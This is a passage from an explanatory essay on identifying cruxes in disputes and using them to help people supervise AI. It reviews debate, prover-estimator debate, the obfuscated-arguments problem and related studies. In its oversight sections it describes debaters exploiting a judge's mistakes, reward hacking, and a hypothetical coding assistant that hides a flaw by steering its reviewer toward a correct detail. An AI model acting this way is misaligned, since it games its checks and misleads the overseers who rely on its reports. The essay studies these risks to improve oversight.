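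GPT-5.4 did best of the nine models tested, with an F1 of 49.5%. It scored 32.2% when Liu and colleagues asked it to list the hidden disagreements directly. All nine models did better with questions than with lists, by 13.5 points on average. None of them is among the strongest models of December 2026. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the conversations and judged the matches.

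Newer models may not do much better, because the tested models failed mostly for lack of information. Given the colleagues' private goals and assumptions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both reached 82.0%. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 28.0% to 75.8%, far above any model's score from the conversation alone. A model that reads Doyle's speech has the same problem if he never mentions how much drivers spend. Asking him a question may help more than reasoning longer about the minutes.

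Liu and colleagues also tested the method in 18 working meetings with 43 participants, using a Qwen3-8B model they had trained to write better questions. The model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed and said they hadn't voiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. But the participants didn't say whether resolving any of these would have changed what they decided, so the disagreements may not have been cruxes.

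*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a related task that compares two speakers' beliefs about a shared search, such as whether the searcher is at the cardboard box or in room 1. The task separates beliefs that contradict each other from beliefs that one speaker leaves out. A test for crux-finders needs this distinction too, because Marsh's silence about drivers' spending doesn't mean he disagrees with Doyle about it.

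### What simulated parties can't show

A simulated party may have no crux. *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a study of group discussions, instructed some agents to advocate an assigned claim and push back firmly whenever anyone doubted it. No fact would change such an agent's stated conclusion, because the conclusion comes from its instructions. The study is about agents whose private beliefs and public statements differ, so even an agent with real premises may not reveal them in the transcript.

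Simulated people also may not change their minds as much as real ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compares models with people who judged the accuracy of headlines. All the models responded to credibility information from an AI, as people did, but the size of the response varied sharply between models. A simulated Doyle might therefore move 5 points in response to evidence that would move the real Doyle 50, which would make a crux look like a minor consideration.

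Asking a simulated party whether the proposed crux is correct doesn't help much. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen a response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false account between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models seemed to rely on rereading their earlier reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer gave a choice without reasons.

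Planted disputes are therefore most useful for ruling models out. If a model can't find the one belief that separates two simple characters, we have little reason to trust it with Marsh and Doyle. A model that succeeds might still fail with real people, whose beliefs are vaguer and more interconnected.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

The easiest test is to ask again after swapping the speakers, rewording the minutes or switching to a different model. If the proposed crux changes from the drivers' share to delivery hours, at least one of the answers is wrong or incomplete. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on their benchmark. When they shuffled the questions and the answer options, the result about whether the two colleagues disagreed stayed the same for more than 92% of questions.

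A model's answer can also be stable because the model ignores the speakers' reasoning. A model that always names the topic with the most coverage in the minutes will choose delivery hours however often the speakers change places. Developers should therefore also make changes that affect the crux. For example, they could edit the minutes so that Doyle expects stock shortages to cost the shops 10% of their takings. He would then keep his forecast even if drivers spent very little, so a good crux-finder should stop naming the drivers' share as his crux.

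Agreement between models can come from a shared bias. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested when models would step into a conflict between people from different cultures. Each of the 158 conversations had ten turns, and the conflict began at a known turn between the third and the eighth. Six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to name the turn at which a mediator should intervene. They were right between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for picking one of the six possible turns at random.

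Five of the six models favoured early turns regardless of where the conflict began. If three of them had agreed on the third turn, their agreement would have reflected this shared tendency and would not have been independent confirmation. These models are old, and the weakness was easy to correct, since training on similar conversations raised three small models to between 92% and 98%. But newer models can share tendencies too. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT shifted readers' impressions of the writers in the same direction on nearly every measure.

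For the same reason, PEEL's root labels still need a human check, even when its models agree closely. A permutation baseline also can't show which of two lists of cruxes is right.

Disagreement between models can mislead too. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) compares the reasoning of AI agents with disagreement among human annotators on 600 cases. In 118 cases, the agents reached the same decision by different reasoning, and the annotators disagreed less about these than about any other group of cases. So when two models give different reasons for a forecast, people may not disagree about those reasons.

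### Why a settlement isn't proof

The end of a dispute doesn't show that a proposed crux was the real one, because people can settle a dispute without finding its crux. AI mediators seem to be good at helping them do so.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people each play an online seller in a quarrel with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Some pairs had an AI mediator built from two GPT-5 models, some had an inexperienced human mediator, and some had none. The mediators could see how much each side cared about a refund, the two negative reviews and an apology.

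After the AI mediator's messages, the average score for negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't fall significantly with human mediators or with no mediator. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI seemed to help them find deals that were better for both, though this result just missed statistical significance.

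Yet the AI didn't clearly prevent more disputes from failing. With the AI, 47% of disputes ended without a deal, compared with 58% with human mediators and 54% with no mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices, so the study also doesn't show how the AI compares with a professional.

One of the AI's suggestions was for the buyer to return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and for both sides to post neutral updates to their reviews. The parties could accept this sensible proposal without ever agreeing on what the listing said. Marsh and Doyle could also agree to close the street only on Saturdays without changing their forecasts for a full closure. Conversely, they might agree that everything depends on the drivers' share and still be too angry to pay for a survey together.

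Observers' opinions of a mediator are an even weaker test of whether it found the crux. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues showed 106 people one intervention by GPT-4 and one by a human novice in the same dispute over a jersey, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. They judged which message looked more likely to help, and a calm, well-written message can look helpful without identifying the crux.

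The parties' later statements aren't decisive either. Lee and colleagues measure a mediator's success by whether the speakers' later messages are more accepting of cultural differences, but acknowledge that people may express acceptance to save face or avoid conflict. If Doyle says "fair enough" after an hour of mediation, someone should still ask him for his forecast.

### What the tests cost

It makes sense to run the quick tests first and save a trial for a model that has passed them, because a trial takes much more work.

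| Test | Rough cost | A false crux passes if | A real crux fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the account is right | A few minutes per person | People accept a fluent but wrong account | They don't know their reason, or won't admit it |
| Ask for forecasts after each answer, without revealing the model's choice | Up to an hour per person | People overestimate how far they would move | It matters only together with another question |
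| Give evidence on the crux or an alternative | About 200 people, and good evidence on both points | The evidence changes minds by another route | The evidence is weak, or people distrust its source |
| Plant a crux in a simulated dispute | Many model runs, and people to check them | The simulation has simpler beliefs than real people do | The planted belief never shows in the transcript |
| Swap speakers, wording or models | A few extra model runs | The models share a bias | The new wording changes the question |

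## Using cruxes to help people supervise AI

So far, people have mostly looked for cruxes to settle disputes. A crux could also help someone supervise an AI system whose work is too long or technical to check in full. If two systems disagree about the work and can reduce their disagreement to one checkable claim, the supervisor only has to check that claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model submits a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing what it does with that input. The reviewing model then disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing model replies that the program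 uses a different version of the library. A person can check which version the program uses without understanding the rest of the change.

### One path through a large argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on exchanges like this. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training should reward honesty, because an opponent would expose a lie. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate.

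Following only one line of argument reduces the judge's work. Suppose the claim that a software change is safe depends on five subclaims, each of which depends on five more, and so on for four levels, giving 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 claims at the bottom. The defending system lists the first five subclaims, and its critic picks the one most likely to be false. The defender breaks that one into five more, and the critic picks again. After four choices, the judge checks a single claim. If a skilled critic's best attempt to find a false claim fails, that is some evidence that the other 624 are sound too.

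Irving and colleagues show how this could work for counting prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. It must also give a count for each half of the range. Because its total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and the critic picks a half with a wrong count. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

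But the critic has to choose correctly at every level. If it has an independent 90% chance of picking the decisive subclaim at each level, it reaches the decisive claim about 66% of the time with four levels and 12% of the time with 20. Even with a 99% chance at each level, it would get through all 20 only 82% of the time.

The person can also misjudge the last claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore separately counts how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the person judges the last claim correctly 95% of the time, the 66% falls to 62%.

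In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge would have to read if the debaters had unlimited computing power. The defender writes out every step of a calculation. The critic can always find a wrong step if there is one, and points the judge to it. For a calculation with about a million simple logical steps, the judge needs only 23 bits of information. Twenty of these identify the disputed step, and the other three give its two inputs and its output.

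### Flaws that nobody can find

A real critic may know an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate explains it with another example about primes.

Suppose the defender claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. The defender divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into five ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false. A quick test shows both systems that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one.

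The argument has a decisive false claim, but neither system can show it to the judge. The critic can only guess which range to dispute. The defender then splits that range into five smaller ones, and the critic has to guess again. After four rounds, the critic has a 1 in 625 chance of having picked the range with the false claim every time. Otherwise, the judge sees a true statement about a range that contains no factor, and the wrong side wins.

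Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments. One remedy is to make the defender write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Scoring doubt instead of finding the flaw

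In prover-estimator debate, the critic has less to do. It is called the "estimator" and only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true. The defender, or "prover", picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a person judges the last one. If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains points in proportion to the size of that error. If it is wrong, it loses points.

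With the thousand-digit number, the estimator can give each range an 80% chance of containing no factor. If there is only one round and somebody can check the range the prover picks, a prover that always says 80% is too low gains 0.2 points on each of the four ranges without a factor and loses 0.8 on the fifth, so picking at random gains it nothing on average. If it could identify the range with the factor, it would gain most by pointing to it, which would expose the flaw in its own argument. The prover also earns points at the start if its answer matches the estimator's view of the main question, so it has little to gain from calling the number prime.

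This protects the supervisor from the bad argument, but it doesn't produce a crux. The supervisor learns that the argument deserves little trust but doesn't learn which claim is false.

A truthful prover can win only if two assumptions hold. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim it raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

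For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. In a linked argument with five essential premises, if each premise has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Here ρ is 5, the highest value possible with five subclaims. Arguments in which every premise is a crux are therefore the least stable.

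Stability also affects how many debates are needed for a useful training signal. The number grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels, so with four levels it is about 16 if ρ is 2 and about 625 if ρ is 5. When the only arguments available for a true answer are unstable, the method tends to reject them.

It isn't clear how many real questions meet these conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims may need separate treatment, such as computer-checkable proofs, while prover-estimator debate handles conclusions based on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The guarantee also doesn't protect against systematic mistakes in human judgment. Their bound on the estimator's computation increases by a factor of about 65,000 when the number of subclaims at each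 level rises from five to ten.

Three researchers found and fixed an error in how the main theorem in an earlier version of the work defined stability. The corrected work is still theoretical, and its recommendations for training language models need testing.

### Whether debate helps judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and it worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit when the judge couldn't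 see the text may have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

Carro and colleagues then tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

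The debate result is encouraging but modest. The participants started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two statements and ended only slightly above it. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Both models already answered most questions correctly without the debates, so they had fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that a debate could change.

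Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe more specifically when debate helps an AI judge. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a second could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points compared with when the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two.

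Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful combinations, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed after full debates. In one of the other two, with gpt-oss-20B as the judge, that share was 82% after hearing only the solver but 31% after a full debate, where the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

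In the successful combinations, the critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit. It gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that would make the program fail. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. So for a single verdict, one good objection may be as useful as a whole debate.

All these experiments used debate to judge finished answers, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models. According to Carro and colleagues' review, Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker model as judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Models can also earn high scores without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than training on an AI grader's scores.

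### Whether anyone finds the decisive point

A judge can reach the right verdict even if the debaters never find the crux. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing crux-finding for supervision, using a method that borrows from CFAR's double crux. Two advisers read each other's arguments and look for the premise, inference or smaller question behind their disagreement. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After up to five turns, a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

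Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level questions on which two advisers had disagreed and one was right. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, all well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Average accuracy was:

| How the judge reached an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate between the advisers | 49.2% |
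| After reading the advisers' independent arguments | 57.0% |
| After the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger adviser of each pair | 64.6% |

Looking for the crux together worked much better than debate, which did no better than choosing at random between the advisers' two answers. But a judge who knew which adviser was usually right could have done slightly better than this method by ignoring the discussion. The method's advantage over debate was much larger for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (21.3 points) than for the other pair (4.3 points).

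We can learn little from these scores about whether a crux helps the judge, because the judge rarely had a disagreement left to settle. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the advisers ended up agreeing in 607 cases and disagreeing in only 12. The judge accepted their shared answer in all but two of the 607, and more than a third of those shared answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Their main results also don't measure whether the advisers named the right crux, so discussing any disputed point might have worked just as well.

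A simpler approach is to tell debaters to address the main unresolved disagreement. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, tried this with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on ten debating topics in English and Chinese. The models were told to identify the most important open disagreement and add something new about it. They repeated earlier arguments less in both languages on one of three measures of similarity in meaning, but the instruction to add something new may be enough to explain this. Nobody scored whether the models had picked the most important disagreement. In Lai's wider study, this similarity measure also matched people's judgments of repetition only weakly.

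Debaters may also fail to notice that they have lost the decisive point. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue about policy and privately estimate their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of at least 75%. Even when copies of the same model debated each other and knew that each had a 50% chance, their average estimate rose to 57.1%. These models are old, but a supervisor should be wary of using a debater's confidence to decide which point is still open.

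Some questions have no decisive fact to find. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and had the option of calling a question debatable. They took sides much more often when they judged answers or took part in debates, even though a tie was allowed. Models judging debates also tended to keep their first opinion, regardless of which models were debating. A supervisor who sees only the verdict could mistake a clash of preferences for a factual question that one side has won.

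### Showing a reviewer where answers differ

No leading AI company has been documented using methods such as debate in its working systems, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). But supervisors can use disagreement between models without a full debate or special training.

For example, the council could have a model write nine reports on the street closure and show an official where they differ. Suppose six reports forecast that takings will fall by more than 5%, and all six assume that drivers bring in at least a third of the money. The other three assume a smaller share and forecast a smaller fall. The official can then ask someone who knows how to survey shoppers to find out what share drivers bring in. If the reports also differ about evening trams, but in a way that is unrelated to their forecasts, the official can leave that question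 for later.

The official needs to see the disputed claim, which reports take each side, the evidence they cite and the forecast each one makes. The official couldn't tell from the question alone whether it mattered. Even if the assumption and the forecast match perfectly, the assumption may not be the crux, so the expert could ask the model to redo the reports with only the drivers' share changed.

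If there is only one report, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest asking a second model for one specific objection and having the official check it. The council could first test this on reports with known mistakes, because if the second model is no better than the official at spotting them, its objections may only waste time.

An expert who reviews only the cases where two models disagree will miss the errors they share. Suppose the council gets 100 AI-written reports on different subjects, and 12 reach a wrong conclusion. A second model disagrees with 25 of the reports, including eight of the wrong ones. An expert who examines all 25 can catch those eight, but the other four are among the 75 on which the models agree. If the expert also examines 15 of those 75 at random, there is about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the four. The random checks add a lot of work, but they are the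 only part of this procedure that could reveal how often the models are wrong together.

### Who chooses the crux

Whoever names the crux decides what the supervisor looks at, so a model that has done poor work could direct attention to something it got right. For example, a coding assistant could write a program that silently skips every input that would crash it, then ask its reviewer to check the library version. The reviewer would see that the version is correct and approve the work.

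In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, the critic chooses where to look and wins by finding a mistake. In prover-estimator debate, the prover chooses where to look, but the scoring is supposed to remove the benefit of choosing badly. A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer has neither a critic with that incentive nor that scoring to protect them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this ordinary situation is a form of consultancy, and that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

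A second system can help by looking for cruxes independently. It should work from the original material without seeing the first system's list, and preferably come from a different developer. If the first system names the library version and the second names the skipped inputs, the supervisor should see both. Agreement between the systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because models can share biases. A system deliberately hiding a flaw might also write the material in a way that makes the flaw hard for anyone to notice. Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers are generally honest, and acknowledge that both their method and debate are vulnerable if one isn't.

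Supervisors should also check some premises that no system selected. Suppose a report has 40 such premises, one of them is false, and the supervisor checks four at random. The supervisor has only a 10% chance of finding the false one. But if a model hid one false premise in each of 30 such reports, and the supervisor checked four in each, the chance of catching at least one would be about 96%. Random checks are better at exposing a pattern of bad work than at protecting any single decision. The model mustn't be able to predict which premises the supervisor will check.

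Finally, the supervisor should be able to reopen any part of the argument. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater that abandons its line of argument loses, which keeps debates short during training. But a person about to approve a change to important software may want to go back to the first five subclaims and follow another one. If each path has a 66% chance of reaching the decisive claim, there is an 88% chance that at least one of two independent paths will reach it. A critic that chose both paths would probably repeat its mistake, so the supervisor should choose the second path or have a different critic choose it.
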